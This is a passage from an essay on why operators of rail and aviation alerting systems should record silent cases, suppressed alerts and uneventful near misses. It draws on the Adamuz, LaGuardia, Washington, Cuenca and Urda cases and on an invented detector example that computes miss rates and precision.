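The invented obstacle detector from the earlier sample records alerts only when its score reaches 0.70 in eight consecutive images. A record of a silent case from the same train might look like this:

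| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | SIL-000092, linked to driver-response record DR-000455 |
| **Train and location** | Unit 31, southbound line, kilometre 27.110, 98 km/h |
| **Time** | 2 April 2027, 05:58:40 to 05:58:43 UTC |
| **System health** | Camera working, self-test passed at 05:12 |
| **Software and threshold** | Detector 4.2.1, model M-19, 0.70 or more in eight consecutive images |
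| **Scores** | Highest 0.78; longest run at 0.70 or more, six images |
| **Inhibit rule** | None active |
| **Sensor inputs** | Front camera, 05:58:25 to 05:59:00, file C-90377 |
| **Operator's action** | Horn at 05:58:41.200 |
| **Hazard present** | Yes, the driver reported a person beside the track |
| **Reason for the silence** | Short of the threshold |

The highest score was above 0.70, so a reader who saw only that figure in the log might conclude that the alarm had failed. The run of six images shows that the software followed its rule.

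Scores take up little storage. A detector that processes ten images a second produces 36,000 scores an hour, which amount to about 144 kilobytes at four bytes each. A company can therefore store the highest score from every image and save video only when the score passes a limit below the alert threshold, such as 0.50.

These records also show how many more false alerts a lower threshold would produce. If reviewers examined 300 cases that fell just short of the threshold and found six real hazards, lowering it to include all 300 would catch those six but add 294 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each hazard could have caused and how much attention the operators can spare.

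Recording scores just below the threshold helps reviewers find only the hazards that the software partly recognised. A detector that was not trained on fallen branches may give a branch a score of 0.02, the same as it gives an empty track.

### Adamuz: the voltage drop that nobody saw

A track circuit is a conventional device for locating trains. It feeds a current through the rails of one section of track. When a train enters, its wheels connect the two rails, the voltage at the receiving end collapses, and the signalling system treats the section as occupied. A broken rail can also interrupt the current, so track circuits sometimes reveal breaks. Telecinco's *Los investigadores del accidente de Adamuz apuntan a que 47 trenes circularon* (2026) reports that Spanish investigators concluded the circuits are meant to detect trains and are not guaranteed to detect a complete break.

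At 21:47 on 17 January 2026, after a train passed a point near Adamuz on the Madrid–Seville high-speed line, the voltage in one circuit fell from 2.182 to 1.540 volts and stayed there. About 22 hours later, an Iryo train derailed at that point and collided with an oncoming train, killing 46 people. According to Sur in English's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*, the evidence is consistent with a broken rail that 47 trains crossed before the derailment. The investigating authority, AITAT, thinks that finding the break would "in all probability" have prevented the accident.

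The reading never triggered an alarm because the current was still flowing by other paths through the return and earthing connections. Hitachi Rail, which supplied the circuits, told the police that the system raises an alarm only below 0.780 volts, according to Diario de León's *La vía de Adamuz se rompió un día antes*. A separate maintenance system stored the lower voltage at a nearby base but sends no real-time alerts. Engineers could consult its records afterwards, and investigators used them to reconstruct the 22 hours.

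Adif denies that it detected a broken rail. Its sources told Cobos (2026), in *Adif defiende que detectó "una caída de tensión*, that a drop of 0.7 volts can have several causes and that track circuits only locate trains. They also put the threshold at a drop of one volt, which does not match Hitachi's figure of 0.780 volts, a drop of 1.4 volts from the initial 2.182. The actual drop of 0.64 volts was too small under either threshold, but a company should be able to state its own threshold without contradiction.

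An alert only has to give somebody a good reason to check. Adif is right that a voltage drop is not a diagnosis, but neither are most alerts. The reading at Adamuz gave two reasons to check. Police investigators found that a sustained drop like this was unusual in the data they studied, and AITAT found no similar change on the neighbouring track, which rules out a shared cause such as the weather.

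Engineers could use the stored voltages to test whether such a drop would make a usable alert. They could write a trial rule, such as alerting when the voltage stays half a volt below normal for ten minutes with no train in the section and no change in neighbouring sections. They could then run the rule over years of old readings from every circuit and count how many alerts it would have raised and how many of those were caused by a fault. The rule would have raised an alert at Adamuz before 22:00. If it would also have raised one every night on intact track, Hitachi's view that the method was unreliable on this line would be correct.

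Adif's original track circuits, designed in the late 1980s, could detect a break in the inner rail but not reliably in the outer one, according to OKDiario's *47 trenes circularon durante 22 horas por el carril ya roto*. *La Guardia Civil señala que Adif sabía desde 1992 que su sistema* (Alba, 2026) reports a police submission of 24 November, which concludes that Adif had known about this limitation since 1992 and that the break was in the outer rail.

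Later decisions left the gap open. A 2018 test confirmed that the replacement equipment would not meet the requirement to detect breaks on the existing installation, yet the equipment received final approval in 2020. Safety documents for the refurbishment rated the risk "intolerable" and its severity "catastrophic". The project's scope excluded break detection, and the hazard register later listed the hazard as cancelled. Adif's high-speed division considered the risk mitigated by inspections, but these are mostly meant to find defects that could lead to a break, and a rail can still break between inspections.

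A transparency standard can make this harder to repeat by requiring a coverage list of each hazard the company has reason to worry about, stating whether the alerting system can detect it on each stretch of line. For the outer rail at Adamuz, the entry would have been "not reliably detected". The company should be able to close such an entry only by attaching a test in which the system detected the hazard or another named measure detected it in time, not by excluding the problem from a project.

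### What the 44 broken rails add up to

Adif has recorded 44 complete rail breaks on the high-speed network since 2017. Track circuits found 18 of them, infrastructure staff 17 and train drivers nine. If every break counts as a hazard and every break found by a person counts as a miss, then:

miss rate = (17 + 9) ÷ 44 = 26 ÷ 44 ≈ 59%

The 44 breaks may not include the one at Adamuz, since each has a finder and nobody found the Adamuz break before the derailment. Including it would make the figure 27 out of 45, or 60%. OKDiario also reports 27 undetected breaks.

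This measures how well the circuits protect trains from broken rails. It is weak evidence of whether the equipment was faulty, because the circuits' main purpose was to locate trains. The average may also hide large differences between lines, and between inner and outer rails, so the company should publish the rate for each.

The breakdown by finder doesn't show how long each break lasted. On 28 October 2026, AITAT recommended that breaks be detected before the next train passes. None of the nine breaks that drivers found met that standard, because a driver normally finds a break by running over it. The published figures don't show whether the other 35 did. A useful record would give the number of trains that passed between the break and its discovery, which was 47 at Adamuz.

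AITAT issued its recommendation without waiting for the final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026). It called for an effective detection rate but did not prescribe a technology or, in the published accounts, set a number. Without a number, Adif and the rail safety agency could reasonably disagree about whether a new system that misses 10% of breaks complies.

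### LaGuardia: vehicles without a reliable track

Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X), is conventional automation. It shows controllers what is moving on the ground by combining radar with signals from transponders, which identify an aircraft or vehicle and report its position. It sounds an alarm in the tower when it predicts a collision. WTOP's *What to know about the safety system that failed* reports that 35 large US airports have it and that the NTSB credited it with preventing a collision in San Diego in 2023, when two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other.

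On 22 March 2026, a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck crossing the runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). Most of the times below come from the cockpit voice recorder, as summarised in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026).

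| Seconds before the recording ends | Event |
|---|---|
| **25** | The fire truck's crew ask to cross the runway. |
| **20** | The controller clears them to cross. |
| **17** | The crew read back the clearance. |
| **9** | The controller tells the truck to stop. |
| **8** | The jet's landing gear touches the runway. |
| **4** | The controller tells the truck to stop again. |
| **About 3** | Red warning lights at the runway entrance go out as the truck reaches the runway's edge. |

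ASDE-X gave no alert. The truck was in a group of seven emergency vehicles without transponders, so the system had to rely on radar. Radar could not separate all seven, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, so the software had no path for the truck to compare with the jet's. The FAA's replay shows two radar returns on the taxiway, and neither crosses onto the runway. Homendy, quoting the FAA's analysis, told reporters that vehicles "merging and unmerging" had prevented "a track of high confidence", according to AsiaOne.

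This silence falls between two rows of the table. The radar sensed the vehicles, but the system never registered the hazard, which was a truck on the runway. Recording it as a hazard not sensed, with low confidence as the cause, is most useful because lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped. Software that can measure its confidence in a track can also log each time that confidence is too low near a runway, and it could notify the controller. A plain message that tracking was unreliable on that taxiway would have warned him that the absence of an alarm no longer meant the runway was safe.

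An alert might not have saved the crew. Rick Castaldo, who helped design the system at the FAA, told the Associated Press that its software cannot predict what a stopped vehicle will do, so an alarm might not have come much before the controller's first call to stop. He also said that, to avoid nuisance alerts, designers had cut alerts back so far that controllers get them "just in time to look up and see the accident". Investigators could test whether an alert would have come in time by rerunning the software with the truck's true path, reconstructed from other evidence, and noting when the alarm sounds.

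The runway entrance lights belong in a separate record. They use ASDE-X data on landing and departing aircraft, and they were red while the emergency vehicles waited. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash* (2026) explains that they are meant to go out two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches the crossing. The truck drove past them on the controller's clearance. The record for the lights should therefore show an alert that the truck driver did not heed, while the record for the tower alarm should show that it was silent and the controller acted unprompted. A standard that allows only one record per accident would lose one of these findings.

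LaGuardia's coverage list would have been easy to write. FODNews lists among its sources a May 2025 FAA notice to airports about transmitters for ground vehicles. The FAA had encouraged airports to fit the transmitters and offered to help pay for them, but after the collision it said it had no details of how common they were. The FAA therefore could not have identified which of the 35 airports had an alarm that was likely to miss a fire truck. LaGuardia has since added transponders to its emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2026).

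### Alerts that a rule suppressed

The passenger jet in the Washington collision had a working collision avoidance system, TCAS, which is also conventional automation. TCAS issues traffic advisories, which tell pilots to look for a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which command them to climb or descend. The jet's crew heard a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS issues none below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Homendy puts the collision at about 278 feet above sea level.

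The rule exists because a command to descend at 300 feet could fly an aircraft into the ground, and a system that reacted to every aircraft around a busy airport would produce constant nuisance alerts during landing, when pilots are busiest. Commands to descend stop at about 1,100 feet, a little before the other commands, and the spoken traffic advisory stops at about 500 feet.

A fair record of the jet's alerts would have one entry for the traffic advisory the system gave and another for the command it did not give, with the inhibit rule as the reason. Recording only the advisory would put the case in the top half of the eight-case table and make it look as though the system had done everything it could.

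A withheld alert can be hard to record because the system may never have generated it. Some software determines that an alert is due and then blocks it, which leaves an event to log. At low altitude, TCAS instead switches to a mode with traffic advisories only, so it has no criteria for issuing a command. A standard that asks for "every suppressed alert" would capture nothing from such a system. The standard should require the software to keep calculating the alerts it would have issued, without displaying them. For older equipment that cannot do this, analysts on the ground can run recorded flight paths through the unrestricted logic.

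Each entry needs the rule's name, the value that set it off (such as the height), the alert that would have appeared, and how the encounter ended. Totals by rule help a company judge how often each rule suppresses a useful alert. If a rule suppressed 400 alerts in a year and reviewers find that 398 were nuisances, the rule is probably sound, but they should look closely at the other two. The record can also support a rule by showing that the suppressed commands would have sent aircraft towards the ground.

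### Finding missed hazards afterwards

The alerting system alone cannot identify every hazard it missed, so a company needs other ways to find them. Each works better for some kinds of hazard than for others.

*Independent sensors.* A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two cameras will both miss a tree in thick fog, but radar may detect it. Evidence can also come from equipment installed for other purposes. After the Adamuz derailment, CIAF (2026), since replaced by AITAT, found notches on the right-hand wheels of three trains that had passed earlier, in a pattern compatible with the marks on the derailed train. A depot that routinely photographs wheels could look for the same notch on several trains that share a route.

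Two independent methods also make it possible to estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. For track faults the estimate is:

total faults ≈ faults found by the system × faults found by patrols ÷ faults found by both

In the earlier invented example, the system found 50 faults and foot patrols found another 10, so the company knows of 60. Suppose the patrols found 30 in all, including 20 that the system had also flagged. The estimated total is then 50 × 30 ÷ 20 = 75. By that estimate, the system missed 25 of 75 faults, or 33%, rather than the 17% calculated from the known faults alone.

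The formula assumes that when one method misses a fault, the other is no more likely to miss it. If both tend to miss faults under station platforms, for example, the true total is higher than the estimate. The figures on Spanish rail breaks aren't enough for even a rough estimate, because they list only one finder for each break. Adif could improve them by checking any surviving voltage records for the 26 breaks that people found, to see how many show a drop like the one at Adamuz.

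Drivers, signallers, maintenance crews and members of the public notice things that no sensor covers. Their reports are evidence about the alerting system only if the form includes whether it had alerted. Staff may not know, so it is safer to fill in that field from the system's log. When an operator acts before any alert, the system has not necessarily missed the hazard, because the alert may have been about to come. Operators who trust the system too much also report less, so it could appear to miss fewer hazards as they become less careful.

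A company that has kept its recordings can run the next version of a detector over them and have people review every disagreement between the versions. This will not reveal hazards that the camera never captured, or hazards that both versions miss because their training images had the same gap. If the company saved video only around alerts, the replay will find almost no missed hazards.

*Planted test hazards.* The company creates the hazard, so it knows the system should raise an alert. Staff can place a dummy beside the track at night, or engineers can insert a recorded obstacle into the detector's video. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way. Software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it.

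Tests can cover dangers that are too rare to wait for. One set of railway images used in research shows people crossing the tracks or lying on them in a shunting yard. But a dummy in good light may be easier to detect than a person in dark clothes, so a miss rate from tests may be too low. The log should clearly mark test hazards so that nobody counts them as real, and it should keep the records of failed tests. In Spain, the 2018 test showed that the equipment could not reliably detect broken rails, but in October 2026 AITAT found that the track circuits still did not guarantee detection.

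### How people judge a detector's misses

Somebody has to decide whether a silent case was a miss and, if so, how bad it was. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* used three experiments to test how people make that judgement. In the first, 33 participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red highlights on the people an AI had supposedly detected. Some sequences had everyone highlighted, while others left out somebody who was hard to see or somebody in plain sight.

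Participants rated each image and each whole sequence from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings. An instruction video explained that the AI only detected people and could not judge whether someone was at risk.

Across the three experiments, people's position relative to the tracks had the strongest effect on participants' ratings of the AI, even though participants had been told it could not process that information. The type of mistake, its plausibility, the number of images affected and the number of people in view also influenced the ratings.

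Reviewers reasonably treat missing a person on the rails as far more serious than missing one on a platform, but this becomes a problem when the company uses their ratings to measure the detector. A detector tested mostly on platforms could get a higher score than a better one tested on open track. The record should therefore have separate fields for whether the system detected the person and how much danger the person was in, and reviewers should fill in the first before they consider the second.

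The experiment used invented misses and participants from a university's volunteer pool, so professional safety auditors might do better. Auditors would still need a rule for what counts as a miss. The experiment varied how many of the ten images were affected, because missing someone for a moment may matter less than missing them throughout.

A workable rule is to count misses per hazard rather than per image, and to record a miss if the system has not alerted by the last moment when the operator could have prevented harm. If a train needs 700 metres to stop and the detector first recognises a person on the line at 300 metres, the system has missed the hazard, even if it recognises the person in every later image.

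### Hazards that nobody ever finds

Every method of finding missed hazards depends on the hazard leaving some trace. A broken rail stays broken until somebody repairs it, so a count of broken rails is probably close to complete, even if some entries come late. But a deer that steps onto the line and off again between trains leaves nothing behind. If the detector was silent, no driver saw the deer and nobody reviewed the video, the log will show normal running for that minute, and no later audit can correct the log.

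For passing hazards, a miss rate based on known cases is usually too low, and the company should label it as a minimum. The company should also report how thoroughly it searched for misses, for example how many hours of video people reviewed from periods without alerts, how many foot patrols went out, and how many planted hazards it used to test the system. Otherwise a company that searches thoroughly and finds 12 missed hazards will look worse than one that never searches and reports none.

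## Why to record cases in which nothing goes wrong

Most of the records described so far come from days on which nobody gets hurt. An operating company that has to pay for them may reasonably ask why it can't learn the same lessons from its accidents. The invented example below shows what it would lose by relying on accidents alone.

A railway runs 1,000,000 train trips in a year, and every train has an obstacle detector. On 500 trips, there is a hazard ahead, such as a fallen tree. The detectors alert on 450 of these hazards and miss 50. They also give 9,550 false alerts. Drivers act on 414 of the 450 true alerts, and they notice and act on 20 of the 50 missed hazards without an alert. The railway has 24 incidents that year.

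| | An incident followed | No incident, hazard present | No incident, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert, heeded** | 4 | 410 | 5,730 |
| **Alert, not heeded** | 9 | 27 | 3,820 |
| **Silence, operator acted** | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| **Silence, no action** | 9 | 21 | 989,950 |
| **Total** | 24 | 476 | 999,500 |

The last two columns together give the eight cases. For simplicity, no driver in the example brakes without an alert or a hazard, and no false alert causes an incident.

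### What the incident files suggest

Suppose the railway keeps files only on its 24 incidents. The detector alerted in 13 of them, and in nine of those 13 (69%) the driver did not heed the alert. In the other 11 (46% of all incidents), the detector gave no alert. A manager who read these files would think that drivers ignore most alerts and that the detector misses nearly half of all hazards.

Both conclusions are wrong. Drivers failed to heed 36 of the 450 true alerts (8%), and the detector missed 50 of the 500 hazards (10%).

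The files mislead because a case gets into them only by ending badly. An unheeded true alert led to an incident in 9 of 36 cases (25%), while a heeded one did so in 4 of 414 (about 1%). An unheeded alert was therefore about 26 times as likely to end up in the files, which is enough to turn 8% into 69%:

(0.08 × 0.25) ÷ (0.08 × 0.25 + 0.92 × 0.0097) ≈ 0.69

Recording only incidents gives a more distorted picture of drivers' responses as those responses get better. If braking for an alert always prevented the incident, the only alerts on file would be those for which the driver did not brake, and a reader would conclude that drivers ignored every alert.

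The same files could also come from a railway where drivers heeded only 225 of the 450 true alerts and the same 24 incidents occurred. There, unheeded alerts led to an incident in 9 of 225 cases (4%) and heeded alerts in 4 of 225 (1.8%). Heeding an alert helps much less on this railway, perhaps because the alerts come too late. The original railway needs to find out what went wrong in 36 cases, while this one may need a different detector, but nobody could tell from the incident files alone which railway they came from.

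In the incident files, nine incidents followed an alert that the driver did not act on and 11 occurred without an alert, so better responses could have prevented at most nine and a perfect detector at most 11. The files don't show how often drivers and the detector already perform correctly, which a manager needs to know before spending money to improve either.

### What the uneventful cases add

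The railway can work out more with each kind of record it adds:

| Records | What the railway can work out |
|---|---|
| **The 24 incidents** | How many followed an unheeded alert, and how many followed silence |
| **Plus the 476 hazards that did no harm** | Unheeded true alerts (8%), miss rate (10%), and the chance of an incident with and without a response (1% and 25%) |
| **Plus the 9,550 false alerts** | Precision (4.5%) |
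| **Plus the 989,950 ordinary movements** | How common hazards are (one movement in 2,000), and how often the detector gives a false alert when the line is safe (just under 1%) |

A company with perfect near-miss reporting would have records of the 476 hazards that caused no harm, but it would not know that 95.5% of its alerts were false, because a false alert is not a near miss.

Precision is so low because safe movements far outnumber hazardous ones. This detector catches 90% of hazards and stays correctly silent in 99% of safe movements. A supplier could truthfully advertise both figures, yet a driver would get about 21 false alerts for every true one. On a line with ten times as many hazards, the same detector would have a precision of about 32%. If a company compares the precision of two detectors on different lines, any difference may therefore be due to how common hazards are on each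 line.

Records of ordinary movements also show which conditions are dangerous. Suppose six of the 24 incidents happened in fog. If 5% of movements ran in fog, the risk per movement was about six times as high as in clear weather. If 25% did, the risk was the same in both.

If the record didn't show whether a hazard was present, the railway could only compare all ignored alerts with all heeded ones. Incidents followed 9 of the 3,856 ignored alerts (0.23%) and 4 of the 6,144 heeded alerts (0.07%), so ignoring an alert would look about 3.6 times as risky as heeding it, and both would look very safe. Among alerts raised when a hazard was present, ignoring the alert was 26 times as risky as heeding it.

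The 25% incident rate for unheeded true alerts comes from only 36 cases, so the real risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 41%. The risk for heeded alerts, estimated at 1%, is very unlikely to exceed 3%. The two groups may also differ in other ways. If drivers mostly fail to respond when the obstacle is already close, some of the nine incidents would have happened even if they had responded. The company can check this by comparing heeded and unheeded alerts that came at similar distances and speeds, but only if its alert records include distance and speed.

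### The close encounters before the Washington collision

Plenty of data on uneventful cases existed before the collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025. The NTSB reported about six weeks afterwards that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings over the same period, or about 11,000 for each of those 85 encounters.

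None of these encounters ended in a collision, so files on accidents would have contained none of them. At the NTSB's board meeting in January 2026, Jana Price, who chaired its safety data group, listed what the various sources held. Price's presentation includes these figures:

| Source | What it held |
|---|---|
| **FAA risk-identification system** | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet |
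| **FAA performance data system** | 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, and 5.6 within 500 feet |
| **Flight data and aircraft position signals** | 15 resolution advisories a month |
| **Reports by staff** | More than 18 close calls a year between aeroplanes and helicopters |

The second row comes to about 790 encounters a year within 1,000 feet. Even if every staff report concerned one of these, staff would have reported only about 2% of them. Some of the rest were probably unremarkable, because pilots around the airport often agreed to keep clear of each other by eye and a controller might see nothing worth reporting. Unlike near-miss forms, automatic data do not depend on anyone's opinion of what is worth reporting, which is their main advantage.

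The totals still don't show how many encounters were dangerous, because counting by distance alone groups well-managed crossings with lucky escapes. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know whether a conflict alert sounded, whether the controller had already warned the pilots, and whether either pilot had mistaken one aircraft for another.

The sources also disagreed. The FAA's data-sharing programme first produced estimates that conflicted with later ones, and there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The 85 very close encounters in 39 months average 2.2 a month, while the performance data system recorded 5.6 a month within 500 feet, over a different period and by a different measure. A transparency standard should set the distances that define a close encounter in advance. To know whether 85 was unusual, an analyst would also have needed figures counted the same way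 from other busy airports with helicopter routes.

People had noticed the danger without the statistics. Staff reported complicated airspace, communication problems, the difficulty of combining controller positions, and helicopters flying above the recommended heights, all of which fit the circumstances of the accident. Almost half of the helicopters on the route involved exceeded its height limit at least once. A helicopter working group, whose work was largely informal, had proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. Some of the data systems were not used to track close encounters, and the organisations involved knew little about what data the others held.

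Uneventful cases affect people's behaviour even when nobody records them. Controllers at Washington often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye, and it kept working. Homendy says this made it harder for a controller to notice when a pilot did not keep clear, especially under a heavy workload. The controllers were learning from thousands of safe outcomes, but nobody was using the data on how close the aircraft had come to each other in some of them.

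### Cuenca: a wrong order with no train in the way

Spain's high-speed railway offers a clearer case because investigators examined an event in which nobody was hurt. On 25 June 2024, a train from Murcia to Madrid passed a stop signal as it left Cuenca station. The driver had misread the signal's red and blue lights. The train protection system, which is conventional automation, detected the mistake and applied the emergency brake.

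The driver phoned the control centre in Albacete. The controller, who did not realise that the train had passed a stop signal, checked that the next section of line was clear and authorised the driver to continue. A colleague became suspicious, and a check of the recordings minutes later revealed the error. The control centre ordered the train to stop and go back to the station, according to laSexta's *La CIAF pidió implementar medidas técnicas que "mitigasen" un posible fallo humano*.

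The Spanish rail accident commission, CIAF, concluded that the controller's look at the line ahead was the only effective barrier against a collision. Because that barrier depended entirely on a person and could therefore fail, the commission asked for technical safeguards, as EFE's *La comisión de accidentes (CIAF) pidió en 2024 tomar medidas* (2026) reports.

CIAF also searched for similar signal passes, found 15 between January 2023 and March 2025, and called them a repeated systemic failure. La Voz de Galicia's *La comisión de accidentes exigió sin éxito a ADIF en julio* (2026) reports that the control centre had no alert for some of them.

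The investigators' report of June 2025 made seven recommendations, five of them to Adif. At the end of 2025, these were Adif's positions on four of the five:

| Recommendation | Adif's position |
|---|---|
| **Study switching off level 1 of the protection system where level 2 also exists, so that drivers see fewer confusing signals** | Not applicable, because of compatibility between trains, European rules and operating conditions |
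| **Until level 2 works, use the automatic route-setting equipment to give interim protection** | Not applicable, because the equipment manages traffic and is not a safety installation |
| **Make the systems on neighbouring sections of line compatible** | Not applicable, and Adif asked for clarification because it did not understand the link with Cuenca |
| **Review how controllers authorise a train to restart after automatic braking** | Open. Adif agreed that a review was needed and proposed changing the rules |

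Adif denies that it rejected the recommendations. In EFE's *Adif niega que rechazara recomendaciones de la comisión de accidentes (CIAF)* (2026), it says it explained in a detailed technical document which measures it could accept, which it would study, and which were already in place or might do harm. It calls Cuenca an "isolated incident".

Some of this is fair. Investigators can make a bad recommendation, and a company that refuses one with reasons is doing its job. But 15 similar signal passes in 27 months are hard to reconcile with an isolated incident, and we know about them only because someone searched the uneventful cases. Adif agreed to the recommendation that matters most for what came later, the review of restart orders, but had not finished the review by the end of the year.

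### Urda: what is known and what is not

In the Urda collision of 28 October 2026, a high-speed AVE train run by the state company Renfe hit a stationary train of the private company Iryo, killing 69 people. The train protection system that had failed on the line is known as LZB. AITAT gives times that differ by a minute or so from the first press accounts. This timeline follows SUR in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026):

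| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **8:31** | LZB fails and the trains on the affected section stop. |
| **8:36** | The control centre at Atocha station in Madrid tells the AVE driver to switch LZB off and on again and continue at normal speed. |
| **8:41** | The Iryo driver receives a message too, but her train does not start. |
| **8:48** | She reports again that she cannot move. |
| **8:53** | The AVE hits the Iryo at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h. |

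This case closely resembles Cuenca. In both, an automatic system had safely stopped the train before a person sent it on, but at Cuenca the line ahead was clear. AITAT has not reached a conclusion about causes. It describes a "chain of faults, instructions and actions", whereas the transport minister initially emphasized human error.

At least one alert reached a driver. *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (La Voz de Galicia, 2026) reports that as LZB failed, the AVE driver's display showed a target speed of zero, which under the drivers' rulebook means that another train occupies the line ahead. The driver stopped and reported the reading to the control centre. The correct reply was a standard message telling him to continue "on sight", at no more than 40 km/h and ready to stop for an obstacle. Instead he got the standard message for normal running, and he asked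 whether that was right.

The record for the driver's cab should show an alert that the driver heeded, followed by an order that overrode it. The control centre needs its own record, and nobody has yet established what it would contain. *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026) leaves open whether the centre's computers raised an alarm and, if so, why staff ignored it, although its headline implies that there was none. LZB might have warned them, and so might Da Vinci, a separate traffic management system that supervises the whole high-speed network and is meant to keep trains running in the same direction apart. According to Igea, at least five people at the centre were responsible for monitoring the two trains or the track.

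It is uncertain how well the control centre's displays were working. The minister said staff could see both trains perfectly, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Un fallo en el sistema 24 minutos antes del choque* (2026). Libertad Digital's *Desaparece del sistema de Adif el primer parte de incidencia* (2026) reports that the first incident log also listed a brief, intermittent loss of information from the track circuits. If so, the train positions on the screens may not have been reliable throughout. The same article, citing unnamed company sources, says the log is no longer in Adif's internal system. This is one outlet's account, and Adif has not confirmed it.

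The remedy depends on the answer. If an alarm sounded and staff did not act on it, investigators should look at how often that alarm sounds when nothing is wrong and how busy the staff were. If no alarm sounded, they should ask whether Da Vinci was meant to detect two trains in one section once LZB had failed. If the alarm appeared on a desk where nobody was responsible for acting on it, the fault lies in how the centre divides the work. AITAT has copies of the signalling event logs, the call log, the video and the voice recordings, and in principle has a year to publish its final report.

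Records of uneventful cases could have shown how close this kind of accident was. El Español's *Iryo pide a la Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria nuevos protocolos tras Urda* (2026) reports that the minister put the number of LZB failures in 2026 at 170, which is about normal for a year. After each failure, controllers had to decide how the stopped trains should restart. Suppose they had used the message for normal running 17 times when they should have ordered drivers to continue on sight, and the train ahead had always moved off in time. On 27 October, a record of wrong messages would have contained 17 cases, even though there had been no collisions.

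One wrong message came to light that morning, but only by phone, when another driver told the controller that normal running was not allowed in those circumstances. The controller corrected that order, but the other trains still set off normally. If the correction had automatically triggered a check of all the other orders from the same outage, somebody might have looked again at the AVE, which ran for about 17 minutes before the collision.

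It is less certain that finishing the Cuenca review would have prevented the Urda collision. The rulebook already had the right message, so clearer rules might not have helped a controller who picked the wrong one. A technical safeguard, which CIAF had also asked for, might have helped. AITAT, however, thinks the rules are incomplete. It says in EFE's *AITAT recomienda implantar marcha a la vista y revisar protocolos* (2026) that they must specifically cover the change from LZB to the backup signalling, and that until they do, every train restarting after an LZB failure should run on sight. It adds that these recommendations do not prejudge the causes.

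### Too much data, at too high a cost?

The company in the example can record all million movements because almost all of them need only one line. At 200 bytes a line, the 989,950 ordinary movements would take about 200 megabytes. The 10,000 alerts would each need a few kilobytes of text and 24 megabytes of video, or about 240 gigabytes in all, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping video of every movement would take about 2.25 million gigabytes if each lasted an hour, more than 9,000 times as much.

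People's time costs more than storage, because somebody has to decide whether each alert pointed to a real hazard. If a reviewer needs five minutes with the video, 10,000 alerts take about 830 hours, roughly half a full-time job. If a crew has to spend an hour on site for each alert, the same number takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. Checking a random sample would cut the work further but make the figures less precise.

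The company can weigh this against what it learns about its false alerts. Drivers in the example responded to 5,730 of them. If each response caused three minutes of delay, the total was about 17,000 minutes, as much as four of the serious overhead-line failures that LNER described. A company that records only incidents has this delay without knowing what causes it.

The cost argument is strongest for small companies. A bus company with 10,000 trips a year and the same hazard rate would meet five hazards, too few to calculate a useful rate. It would still have to buy the software and train the staff. Such companies should record the same fields but pool the results, for example through the supplier of the alerting system or an industry body. The supplier should not be the only holder of the pooled data, since it has an interest in the result.

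### Records that nobody reads

The most serious objection is that organizations already have records of uneventful cases and don't use them. The FAA had thousands of close encounters on file. The voltage readings at Adamuz went unread in a maintenance system for 22 hours. Adding more data could make the important entries harder to find.

Reading a record need not take much effort, however. After a train moved off at Cortes de Navarra in May 2025 because an order to hold it reached the wrong driver, the inquiry by CIAF (2026) examined 98 ordinary conversations between drivers and control centres. The calls were already recorded, so this required no new equipment. La Voz de Galicia reports that both sides systematically broke the rules by identifying trains imprecisely, not repeating messages and leaving out confirmations. Investigators took the sample in December 2025, ten months before Urda,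 and some of the conversations came from sectors that Atocha managed.

Cuenca is also a case in which somebody read the record and found the mistake within minutes, while the train was still moving. The difference from Washington is that one person had a specific suspicion, the authority to check and a recording within reach.

Software can do some of the review by comparing each day's figures with limits fixed in advance. It can list every hazard where the operator did not act, every alert that came too late to help, and every restart order that does not match the signalling data. That would reduce the 10,000 alerts in the example to a few hundred cases that deserve a person's attention, but it helps only if there are staff to look at them. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reports that more than a month after Urda, AITAT still had not filled all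 the posts in its rail branch and was sending air and maritime technicians to the site.

### False reassurance

A long run of uneventful cases can persuade people that a danger is under control, especially if a company counts every unheeded alert as correctly dismissed when no harm followed. The invented railway had 3,847 such alerts, 27 of which were true.

Zero collisions can also be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to conflict alerts, the 85 very close encounters near Washington are compatible with a true rate of up to one collision per 28 such encounters. At 2.2 encounters a month, that is one collision every 13 months. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and a longer history without collisions would lower it, but it shows that three years without a collision were compatible with a serious risk.

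A lack of reports does not show that an operator is safe. The US Army's safety reporting system contained no accidents, near misses or hazard reports for its helicopters near the airport, according to Price's presentation. Participation in voluntary reporting was limited, and the Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they flew too high. Anyone who compared operators by number of reports would have ranked the Army among the safest.

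Targets make underreporting worse, because managers who earn a bonus for fewer near misses can get it most easily by recording fewer of them. Automatic records are harder to influence, but a company can still choose a threshold that makes its numbers look good, which is another reason to record every threshold change and who approved it.

### What records can do without a duty to act

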